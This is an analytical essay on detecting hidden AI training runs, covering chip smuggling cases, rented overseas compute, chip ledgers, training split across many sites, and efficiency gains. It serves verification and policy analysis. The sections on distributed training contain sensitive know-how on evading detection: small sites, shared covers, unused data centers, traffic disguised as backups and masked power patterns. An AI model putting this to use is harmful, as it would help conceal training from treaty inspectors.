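Smugglers avoid export licenses, but they still need companies, warehouses, bank accounts and paperwork. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes several examples. In Tampa, prosecutors say the buyer was a real estate company that had never completed a deal. In Houston, they say, Nvidia's labels were replaced at a warehouse with those of SANDKYAN, a brand that doesn't exist.

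In the Super Micro case, the company's compliance team inspected the buyer's site in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that the team had seen dummies and that the real servers were already in China. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be nearly 17,000 chips. The indictment also describes a recording in which a Taiwanese broker, Willy Sun, and others use a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers the night before a government inspection. Sun pleaded guilty in November 2026.

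Prosecutors have brought more cases since the period Epoch's estimate covers. In August 2026, Taiwan charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. Of those servers, 74 allegedly reached China. Prosecutors consider a senior Nvidia manager the central figure, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. In October, American authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) alleges that he used false paperwork and shipped the servers through third countries.

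Trade statistics can reveal smuggling that prosecutors have not found. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have to deceive Malaysian customs but have less reason to deceive Chinese customs, because selling these chips is legal in China. If the whole $3.2 billion difference were smuggled servers with the same mix of chips as in the Super Micro case, it would correspond to about 100,000 chips. Some of the difference may have innocent causes, since two countries' trade figures often disagree when goods pass through a third.

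Searches of individual records find much less. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. In Chinese procurement records from a six-month period, C4ADS found only 56 restricted chips, which universities and research institutes had bought as part of larger contracts. These records list the buyer, unlike trade statistics.

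Most of this evidence comes too late to help find a training run, and it tracks chips only as far as the border. The Super Micro inspections took place in 2025, but the first details of the scheme became public in 2026, by which time a developer could have finished a four-month run. Epoch points out that catching a repeat offender often exposes earlier deliveries, so prosecutions are more useful for estimating how many chips a rival has than for warning how it is about to use them.

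### Legal sales

Selling Nvidia chips to China legally makes them easier to trace but also gives Chinese developers more efficient hardware. Before the United States restricted Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, China had spent almost $18 billion importing H20s, which amounted to about 220,000 H100 equivalents. According to Epoch, demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when the United States lifted the restriction in July, though China then limited H20 imports itself.

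American policy has since loosened. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls American technology exports, replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a seller can ship at most half as much of each product to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States. Buyers must also check who uses the chips remotely. An observer with access to the license files would know who received the chips and how many, which nobody knows for smuggled chips.

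The rule allows sales of the H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. The cap probably rules out sales on that scale. If it applies to each year's shipments, Nvidia would have to sell six million H200s in the United States to sell three million to China, and six million is more than all the chips that Epoch expects it to make in 2026.

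Around May 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had orders for the H200 but had not shipped any. American regulators required Chinese customers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing had told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only abroad. If companies obeyed Beijing, an observer could be more confident that data centers in China run on Chinese chips, but the black market suggests that many companies disobey.

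### Computing rented abroad

Chinese developers can also train on Nvidia chips outside China. The efficiency gap then makes no difference, because the data centers there use the same hardware as American ones. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data, planning to train models on servers there and take the results home. Monitoring the internet would not have revealed the transfer, because the engineers carried the data in suitcases.

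The data center is easier to study than one in China because local authorities can allow flights over it and ask the utility for its electricity records. But neither the flights nor the records show who is renting the chips. In this case, the developer's subsidiary in Singapore had signed an earlier rental agreement. When Singapore tightened its controls, the Malaysian provider asked its client to set up a local company to avoid scrutiny, according to Tom's Hardware. Malaysia's government began to check the story only after the press had reported it, so until then the provider knew more about the run than the government did.

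Such rentals are probably a large part of the computing that Chinese companies use. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that about a million H100e of this computing is outside China, which would be enough for eight simultaneous 120-day reference runs. ChinaTalk argues that Washington cannot know how Chinese customers use it unless providers are required to identify them.

Since November 19, 2026, American rules have required chip sellers and data centers to investigate their customers' owners, including indirect ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center that will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Providers that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a license.

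The threshold is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives it as a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. At 40 percent utilization, they could complete about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in 120 days while drawing less than 1 MW. A provider's customer records could therefore reveal training runs so small that satellites have little chance of finding them.

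A developer could try to stay below the threshold by renting from several providers. The rule adds up computing across data centers that share work over a network, but this doesn't help if the providers don't know about each other's customers. Morrison Foerster also advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. If they do, an observer could more easily attribute those sites.

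The exemption for commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social media, is harder to police. Epoch AI notes that many of these systems now use large transformers, the type of network behind language models. To tell whether the exemption applies, a provider would have to know what its customer is training, which customers often want to keep secret.

The rule also requires licenses for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found American companies with Chinese owners leasing or selling advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

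A government planning a secret run would have good reasons not to rent chips, because the provider could report the run, copy its data or switch off the machines. Renting suits companies that want better chips and don't mind if someone eventually finds out.

### What the world's chip ledger leaves open

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's ledger of the world's AI chips to set their rough limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Epoch traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to specific owners. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 3.36 million belong to various other owners worldwide and 1.12 million to owners in China.

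Most of the 3.36 million are probably not hidden. Epoch says this category includes smaller cloud companies, national AI projects, research laboratories and ordinary businesses that buy their own chips. One of those cloud companies, CoreWeave, is well known and has 850 MW of data centers.

The 1.12 million chips in China matter more for finding a Chinese training run. Epoch infers that companies in China bought them through official channels, but its ledger, which covers both Huawei's chips and legally imported Nvidia chips, doesn't divide them by company. So the ledger is least detailed for China, where an American observer most needs to know who has the chips.

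Even when a chip's owner is known, the chip may be somewhere else or used by someone else. Epoch generally counts a chip when Nvidia delivers it to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. If that company's customer later smuggles the chip to China, the ledger can still list it under the wrong owner. Epoch added a separate estimate of smuggled chips in April 2026, but the estimate is statistical and doesn't identify individual chips. Epoch lists rented chips under the cloud provider that owns them, so a Chinese training run on rented chips in Malaysia would use only chips that count as traced.

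The ledger also contains ordinary mistakes. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. Correcting this removed around 1 million H100e, or 5 percent of the world total, from the category of other owners. The error was eight times as large as the cluster needed for the reference run.

Checking the ledger against real machines can reveal missing chips. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found only about 86,000. The other 50,000 may be in China, or there may be another explanation. Nvidia could do this check because it had access to the sites, which Chinese operators have no reason to grant a foreign government without an agreement. Even with access, inspectors would have to switch the machines on, as the dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest.

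## Splitting one training run across many sites

A developer with enough chips for the reference run can split it across many data centers, each small enough for satellite searches to miss. Less efficient chips make this more expensive, because each site does less of the work for the same power.

### Why training favors one place

In each training step, the chips process one batch of data and have to combine their results before the next step begins. They update each other several times a second, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

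Developers can divide a training run among chips in several ways. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications among chips, which causes so much traffic that developers usually keep it within one machine. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few of the model's layers. Data parallelism gives each group a full copy of the model and a share of every batch, so the groups need to exchange updates only once per step. That makes it the simplest method to use over long distances.

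Exchanging updates even once per step means sending a lot of data, because each update contains a number for every parameter. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter V3 model this way would take 5,000 years over connections with a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

### Fast links between campuses

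Large companies can avoid this problem by laying their own fiber. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data center buildings, and Nvidia tested the same approach on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Both examples come from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, which also analyzes a much larger hypothetical case.

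In that design, 23 data centers next to American gas power plants share a 10-gigawatt training run. A 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber connects them, and light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel around it. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and each training step takes about five seconds. If neighboring sites can exchange 6 × 10^15 bits per second, each exchange takes about 220 milliseconds, so the run would last at most 5 percent longer than it would at a single site. The fiber and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

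Distance is therefore not much of an obstacle for a rich developer. But each site in this design has 300 to 800 MW of capacity, making it far too large to hide. Epoch AI considers computing easy to track when it is in large data centers linked by dedicated fiber, even if there are many of them.

### Merging at intervals

Low-communication methods let each site train alone for many steps before it merges its results with the others. The best known is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe its newest version, which works as follows:

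1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy without waiting for the others, adjusting the parameters after every batch.
3. The software divides the model into 24 fragments. At every step, the sites send their versions of one fragment to a central program, so each fragment has its turn once every 24 steps.
4. The central program waits for at least one site, and a little longer if there is time. It then averages the changes that the sites have made to the fragment since its last merge.
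5. The program applies this average to the shared version of the fragment, along with part of the changes from earlier merges. It sends the result back, and each site overwrites its own version.

The average in step 4 gives more weight to sites that have processed more data:

average change = sum of [weight × (site's version − last shared version)] ÷ sum of weights

The sites keep training while the data travel, and if one of them fails, the others carry on without it.

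A simple formula gives the approximate bandwidth that each site needs in each direction:

bandwidth = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ seconds between merges

For a model with 5 billion parameters, 4 bits per parameter and 24 seconds between merges, the formula gives 0.83 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). Douillard and colleagues simulate the same case with eight sites and get 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for ordinary data parallelism.

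Suppose the reference run trains a model with 2 trillion parameters and takes 10 seconds per step. Exchanging 16-bit updates after every step would take 3,200 Gbit/s per site, or several times more if the chips had to wait for each exchange. Exchanging 4-bit updates every 24 steps would take only 33 Gbit/s. By Epoch AI's figures, a single pair of optical fibers can carry 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s each. A state that controls its own fiber network would have little trouble supplying either amount.

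### What developers have shown

The largest low-communication run on record as of March 2026 produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Up to 20 participants, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained it over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) reports that the participants computed for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds merging their results, so the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time. INTELLECT-1, an earlier run with 10 billion parameters and up to 14 participants, reached 82 percent.

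To save bandwidth, each participant in the Covenant run sent only the largest 1 in 64 of its changes, rounded to 2 bits, and saved what it left out for later rounds. Lidin and colleagues report limits of 0.5 Gbit/s for downloads and 0.11 Gbit/s for uploads, but each participant had to download about 2 gigabytes from each of 19 others in 70 seconds, which takes more than 4 Gbit/s. The limits may apply to each of a participant's eight chips, or the unit may be wrong. Even the higher speed is modest for a data center.

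Google has also tested its method over real distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that Google trained across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. The eight groups of chips trained about as fast as they would have in one data center, and more than 20 times as fast as with conventional methods over the same links.

These runs are tiny by frontier standards. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's total and less than a two-thousandth of the reference run. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in such projects has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. It thinks frontier-scale training over the internet is technically feasible but doubts that the small companies and volunteers behind these projects can gather enough chips this decade.

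*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that train across their own clusters from communities that train over the internet. A secret state program could have as much money and control over its hardware as a large company, but use sites as small as a community's.

It is less certain that the model would be as good as a conventionally trained one. Covenant-72B scored 67 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above two conventionally trained models of similar size. But one of those, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, dates from 2023, and the training data differed. In a more careful comparison, Douillard and colleagues found that training with eight groups gave similar quality to conventional training, but only for models of up to 9 billion parameters. With 16 groups, a small model's average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 33.6.

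Merging gets harder with more sites because the sites' changes point in almost unrelated directions and partly cancel out. A plain average over 20 sites is about 22 percent as large as a single site's change, and over 60 sites it is about 13 percent. Google's software corrects for this by averaging size and direction separately, which helped noticeably with 16 groups. Neither Google's tests nor the Covenant run used more than 20 sites at once.

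### China's 98 percent claim

China has a national research network, the Future Network Test Facility, with 55,000 kilometers of optical links across 40 cities. Its director, Liu Yunjie, told the state-run Science and Technology Daily that computing centers on this network together reach 98 percent of a single center's efficiency, according to Gizmodo (2025). Introl, a data center contractor, treats that figure as unvalidated in its blog post *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*. The post also cites the South China Morning Post, which reported that each training step for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes about 16 seconds on the network and would take over 20 seconds longer without it.

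The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) highlights a different experiment, in which the network carried 72 terabytes of radio telescope data. Introl says the transfer took just under 1.6 hours, which works out to about 100 Gbit/s. At that speed, sending one 16-bit update for a 200-billion-parameter model would take 32 seconds, twice as long as the whole training step. So if the 98 percent figure is correct, either the network has much more capacity than this transfer used, or the sites exchange much less than full updates.

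Pipeline parallelism would be one way to exchange less data between sites. *GeoPipe* (Zhang, 2025) tested it between data centers with Huawei's Ascend chips and cut the share of time chips sat idle by up to 79 percent. If the chips had been idle 40 percent of the time before, a cut that large would still leave them idle about 8 percent of the time. The 98 percent figure is plausible, since Epoch's design also loses less than 5 percent, but so far its only source is the project's director.

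### How many sites the reference run would need

Satellite searches start to miss data centers below about 10 MW. To keep every site under that size, an operator would have to split the reference run across about 20 sites with Nvidia's machines, which would draw 195 MW in total, or 45 to 60 sites with Huawei's, which would draw 450 to 600 MW. By Epoch AI's estimates, 10 MW supports about 12,000 H100e with the hardware at Colossus 2 but fewer than 5,000 with the hardware at Horinger.

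Each site needs a building, a power connection, guards and a repair crew, so the efficiency gap more than doubles the cost of splitting the run. If the developer could train in 8-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's chips, it would need only about 10 sites, and the difference would be even larger.

Splitting a run can also waste computing. Epoch AI notes that with an earlier version of DiLoCo, going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computing. It extrapolates that training across 10,000 sites would take six times as much computing as training at one. The last column of the table applies this extrapolation to the reference run. Each added site contributes computing but also raises the total needed.

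| Machines | Sites if splitting wastes nothing | Sites with Epoch's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72, 40% utilization | 20 | 40 |
| CloudMatrix 384, 40% utilization | 45 | 110 |
| CloudMatrix 384, 30% utilization | 60 | 160 |

The last column is probably too pessimistic, because newer versions of DiLoCo lose less. An operator could also join neighboring sites with fast fiber and treat them as one. But any penalty for splitting the run hurts the developer with less efficient chips more, because it starts with more sites.

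Splitting a run reduces the time lost to chip failures, and this would help Huawei's chips more because the reference run takes about 309,000 of them, compared with 96,000 Nvidia chips. When a chip fails in an ordinary run, all the others have to stop, and more chips mean more failures. In a simulation by Douillard and colleagues at Google, 300,000 chips did useful work 80 percent of the time in one group and 96 percent in eight groups. With 150,000 chips, splitting raised the figure only from 88 to 98 percent. The simulation assumes that each chip fails once a year, a rate that Google chose arbitrarily.

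A developer could also combine sites with different chips. Google trained one model on two generations of its own chips without losing quality. The slowest groups were 18 percent slower than the fastest before Google added further delays. A Chinese developer that did half the reference run on Nvidia's chips and half on Huawei's would need about 33 sites. But a 10 MW Huawei site would do less than half as much work as an Nvidia site of the same power, a much larger difference than Google tested.

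### The chance of finding at least one

More sites give the observer more chances. Suppose that the observer finds each site with probability p, and that finding one site doesn't make finding another any more or less likely. The probability of finding at least one of n sites is then:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance of finding each site | 20 sites | 45 sites | 60 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 36% | 45% |
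| 5% | 64% | 90% | 95% |
| 10% | 88% | 99% | over 99% |

An operator can use the same formula to decide whether to split the run. Suppose a single site large enough for the whole run had a 50 percent chance of discovery. Splitting it into 20 sites would lower the overall risk only if each had less than a 3.4 percent chance. With 45 sites the limit is 1.5 percent, and with 60 it is 1.1 percent. Less efficient chips require more sites, so each site must be harder to find for splitting to lower the risk.

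The formula fails if all the sites depend on the same cover, such as one front company or one building design. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the observer understands the cover and has a 10 percent chance of finding each site, and a 50 percent chance that the observer doesn't understand it and finds none. The average chance per site is still 5 percent, but the chance of finding at least one is 44 percent instead of 64 for 20 sites, and 50 percent instead of 95 for 60 sites, and adding more sites can't raise it above 50 percent.

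Finding the sites also helps little if they look like ordinary data centers. China has more than 1,000 data centers, averaging about 24 MW, so a 10 MW site would not stand out. An observer could have good pictures of all 60 sites in a training run without suspecting any of them. Detection then depends on the probability of recognizing what a site is for. If that is 0.1 percent per site, the chance of recognizing at least one is 2 percent for 20 sites and 6 percent for 60.

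With such a cover, the operator doesn't have to stay below 10 MW. It could use four 50 MW sites with Nvidia's chips, or nine to twelve with Huawei's. It may not have to build these sites, since Introl cites reports that up to 80 percent of new computing capacity is unused at some Chinese data centers. Huawei's air-cooled servers fit the standard racks in such buildings, which makes the less efficient hardware easier to disguise there.

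Splitting a run across more sites helps a treaty inspector find a violation but doesn't help a government that wants to sabotage the run. One undeclared site may be enough for the inspector to prove a violation, and its owner, suppliers and cables can lead to the others. A saboteur has to find most of the sites, because the remaining ones could continue training without those lost. If each site has a 5 percent chance of being found, the saboteur would find on average one of 20 sites or three of 60, which is 5 percent of the computing in both cases.

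### Cables, crews and power use

A single hidden site can disconnect from outside networks, but the sites in a split run have to exchange data. At 33 Gbit/s, each site would send about 43 petabytes (43 million gigabytes) in 120 days. The sites have to merge each fragment every four minutes, so couriers with hard drives could not replace the cables.

Epoch's design would need 4,800 kilometers of new fiber, which is visible while workers bury it. A secret program in China could probably use existing lines instead, such as those of the Future Network Test Facility. An observer with access to a carrier's traffic might notice dozens of buildings exchanging similar amounts of data around the clock. The operator can encrypt the data and describe the traffic as backups, but if it uses Huawei's chips, it has to do this at two to three times as many sites.

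Dispersal also takes more people. Baker and colleagues note that the value of whistleblower programs depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. Suppose that each site needs 15 people for round-the-clock repairs and security, and that each person has a 0.1 percent chance of informing a foreign government. With 20 sites and 300 people, the chance that at least one person informs is 26 percent. With 60 sites and 900 people, it is 59 percent. The real chances could be much lower, because a technician who replaces servers doesn't have to know which model they train.

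The sites' electricity use might also show that they are part of the same training run. In the Covenant run, all participants computed for 20 minutes and then paused for about 70 seconds. If 60 data centers did this, their power use would drop at the same moments all day, which would be hard to explain as ordinary business. But Google's newer method removes this shared pattern, since each site keeps computing at its own pace while the data travel. An operator who preferred the older method could hide the drops by running other work during the pauses. An observer would also need detailed power measurements from many sites at once, which a rival's utilities are unlikely to share.

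## Training methods that need less computing

All the figures for the reference run are based on 10^27 FLOP, but a developer with better methods can reach the same capability with fewer operations. It then needs fewer chips and less power and cooling, whoever makes the chips. Researchers call this algorithmic efficiency, although much of the improvement comes from better training data.

### How fast methods improve

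Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* measures an improvement by how much more computing the old method would need to reach the same capability. Multiplying this gain by the computing a developer really uses gives the effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

A developer whose methods are three times as efficient can train last year's model with a third of the computing, or a better model with the same amount.

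Estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency range from less than twofold to sixtyfold. One common approach is to pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with the least computing, and see how quickly that amount falls. There are few such models, so the results are noisy. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that to a full year gives a 240-million-fold gain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns about this case and calls the method quite unreliable. It gives a range of twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold.

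*The Price of Progress* (2025) instead uses the falling price of running open models and, after dividing out the effect of cheaper hardware, estimates progress of about threefold a year. The highest estimate, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, depends on subjective weights for different capability levels. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates 1.6-fold a year for models of the same size trained on the same data.

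Holding the data fixed leaves out a large part of the gain in training efficiency. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Over those six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of about 44 times, or 1.9 times a year. But their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the reference run, and they suspect that data quality matters less for larger models.

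Some gains also grow with the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern transformers with LSTMs, the older design they replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The paper extrapolates this trend to much larger runs and concludes that two changes whose gains grow with scale may explain most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. If so, a developer that uses better methods to shrink its run loses part of the gain, because the methods help less at a smaller scale.

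Epoch AI's article gives a best guess that training methods become ten times more efficient each year, counting the training that follows a model's main run, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Its author says this estimate might change from one day to the next. Threefold a year is a reasonable cautious figure, but nobody can rule out a much faster pace.

### OpenAI's loss data

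*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports measurements of how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining, the main run in which a model learns from a large collection of text. A perplexity of 3 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity is called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI companies to compare their models on this measure and base shared safety standards on it.

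OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Ajeya Cotra, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Tom Cunningham analyzed the results for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

This does not mean that algorithmic efficiency is improving seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a developer uses more computing. Separating the two causes would require knowing each model's training compute. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of research at once and used computing capacity it had already built up. If so, much of the acceleration would be a one-time jump.

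The measurements may also be imperfect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the graph may not correct for this. OpenAI also admits the test sample is small. Mowshowitz still thinks the acceleration is probably real.

Pachocki expects that AI could help produce a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Scher and Thiergart raised the same possibility in discussing verification, since finding better algorithms is intellectual work that AI may automate relatively early.

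### How long it takes to cancel the efficiency gap

A developer with less efficient chips can wait until better methods make up for them. The waiting time is:

t = ln(gap) ÷ ln(yearly gain)

For an efficiency gap of 2.3 and a threefold yearly gain, t is 0.83 ÷ 1.10, or 0.76 years (about nine months). By then, the developer could train the same model on Huawei's machines using as much power as Nvidia's machines would have needed at the start. The table also includes a gap of six, about the largest that the chips' specifications support.

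| Yearly gain | Estimate | Months to cancel a gap of 2.3 | Months to cancel a gap of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach, with data and model size fixed | 21 | 46 |
| 3-fold | *The Price of Progress* | 9 | 20 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 4 | 9 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, for catching up | 2 | 5 |

The same formula shows how much time the efficiency gap gives an observer. Suppose a government worries about a capability that currently requires the reference run. On CloudMatrix machines at 40 percent utilization, the run would draw 450 MW now, 150 MW after a year of threefold progress and 50 MW after two years. It would fall below the detection threshold of about 10 MW after about three and a half years, compared with about two years and eight months on Nvidia's machines. The difference is again nine months, whatever the detection threshold. If progress were tenfold a year, the difference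 would be only four months.

Scher and Thiergart give a smaller example. If better methods cut the computing needed to a third each year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024, and the power needed would fall from about 10 MW to about 1 MW. They conclude that to catch training up to a fixed capability, monitoring has to cover a growing share of the world's computing or start out broad.

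### Catching up with last year's models or today's

Better training methods may not help a rival match the newest models, because the leading developers use better methods too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a tenfold gap in computing stays tenfold if an improvement benefits both sides equally.

Leading developers have tended to use the computing they save for larger runs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If this continues for a year while methods become three times as efficient, a developer with the same Huawei machines would need 150 MW to match the model the reference run produces today. Matching the leader's new model would take 2,250 MW. Both figures assume the developer knows all the new methods.

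The fivefold growth may not continue at that pace. In its article on algorithmic efficiency, Epoch AI notes a recent year in which models improved without much growth in training compute, and Mowshowitz finds little difference in pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. But the leaders are not using less computing overall. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and estimates that computing spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. More of the money may be going to experiments, later stages of training and serving users.

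A developer can save a lot of power by training its model a few months after the leader. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In seven months, training methods become 1.9 times as efficient if efficiency triples each year, and 3.8 times as efficient if it grows tenfold. A developer that trained a model seven months after the leader could therefore do the reference run's work on CloudMatrix machines with about 240 MW at the slower rate of improvement or 120 MW at the faster one, instead of 450 MW. The leader would have used 195 MW with Nvidia machines. So a delay like the one Chinese developers already have may be enough to cancel the efficiency gap.

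This only works if the developer has the new methods. Finding them takes many experiments, and Epoch AI thinks companies with more computing probably have the advantage. They can test more ideas at full scale and pay researchers more. After adjusting for prices, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek.

Copying an existing kind of model takes less computing than developing the first one. DeepSeek released R1 within months of OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and speculates that o1 took ten times as much. Spread over 120 days at 40 percent utilization, training R1 would draw less than 1 MW on Nvidia's newer machines and less than 2 MW on Huawei's, so satellites would probably not detect it on either.

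### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. For example, the teacher might write out solutions to thousands of mathematics problems, and the weaker model learns to produce similar solutions. In an early demonstration, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the computing. Such figures leave out the computing used to train the teacher.

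The savings are smaller when the student has to do well at many tasks. DeepSeek distilled R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, into several smaller models. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent. Distilled models scored 62.1 percent with 32 billion parameters, 49.1 percent with 7 billion, and 33.8 percent with 1.5 billion. Epoch AI judges from several such cases that distillation can probably reduce the computing needed severalfold, but not tenfold.

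In 2026, distillation became a dispute between governments. Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of training on the outputs of its Claude models. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens of these outputs, while about 4 billion are enough to distill R1. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

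Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The article also quotes an American official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one reason among several. Their account fits Epoch AI's estimate better, since a several-fold saving can't make up for a tenfold shortage of computing.

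A developer that distills an American company's model has to send millions of requests to the company's servers. This leaves evidence that satellite images can't show, and the company can look for suspicious accounts. The evidence points to a developer but not to the data center where the training takes place.

A secret project could avoid the company's servers by using an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI estimates that the best of these have trailed the best closed models by only four months since January 2026. Generating text takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, so producing 100 billion tokens with a model like R1 would take about 7 × 10^21 FLOP. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of the reference run, too little to notice on any company's chips. But distilling an open model mostly helps a developer approach that model's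 level, and reaching today's frontier would take more than distillation.

### From one large run to many small jobs

After pretraining, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as programming problems, software checks the results, and training makes successful approaches more likely. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. For comparison, Epoch AI describes an 8-point gap on its index of AI capabilities as similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

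Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't reflect this second stage at all. An observer who estimates a rival's progress from its largest pretraining run also misses gains from this stage. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open models with the same perplexity and found that they still improved about half as fast as the best open models overall (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If leading closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov does not assume, a rival could keep making considerable progress without any larger pretraining run for outsiders to detect.

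Reinforcement learning is also harder to recognize. Much of the computing goes into generating attempts at problems, which is the same kind of work as answering users. Copies of the model can generate these attempts separately, with occasional updates from the chips that do the training, so the work doesn't have to happen in one building. From outside, a data center that generates attempts for a secret model looks much like one that runs a chatbot.

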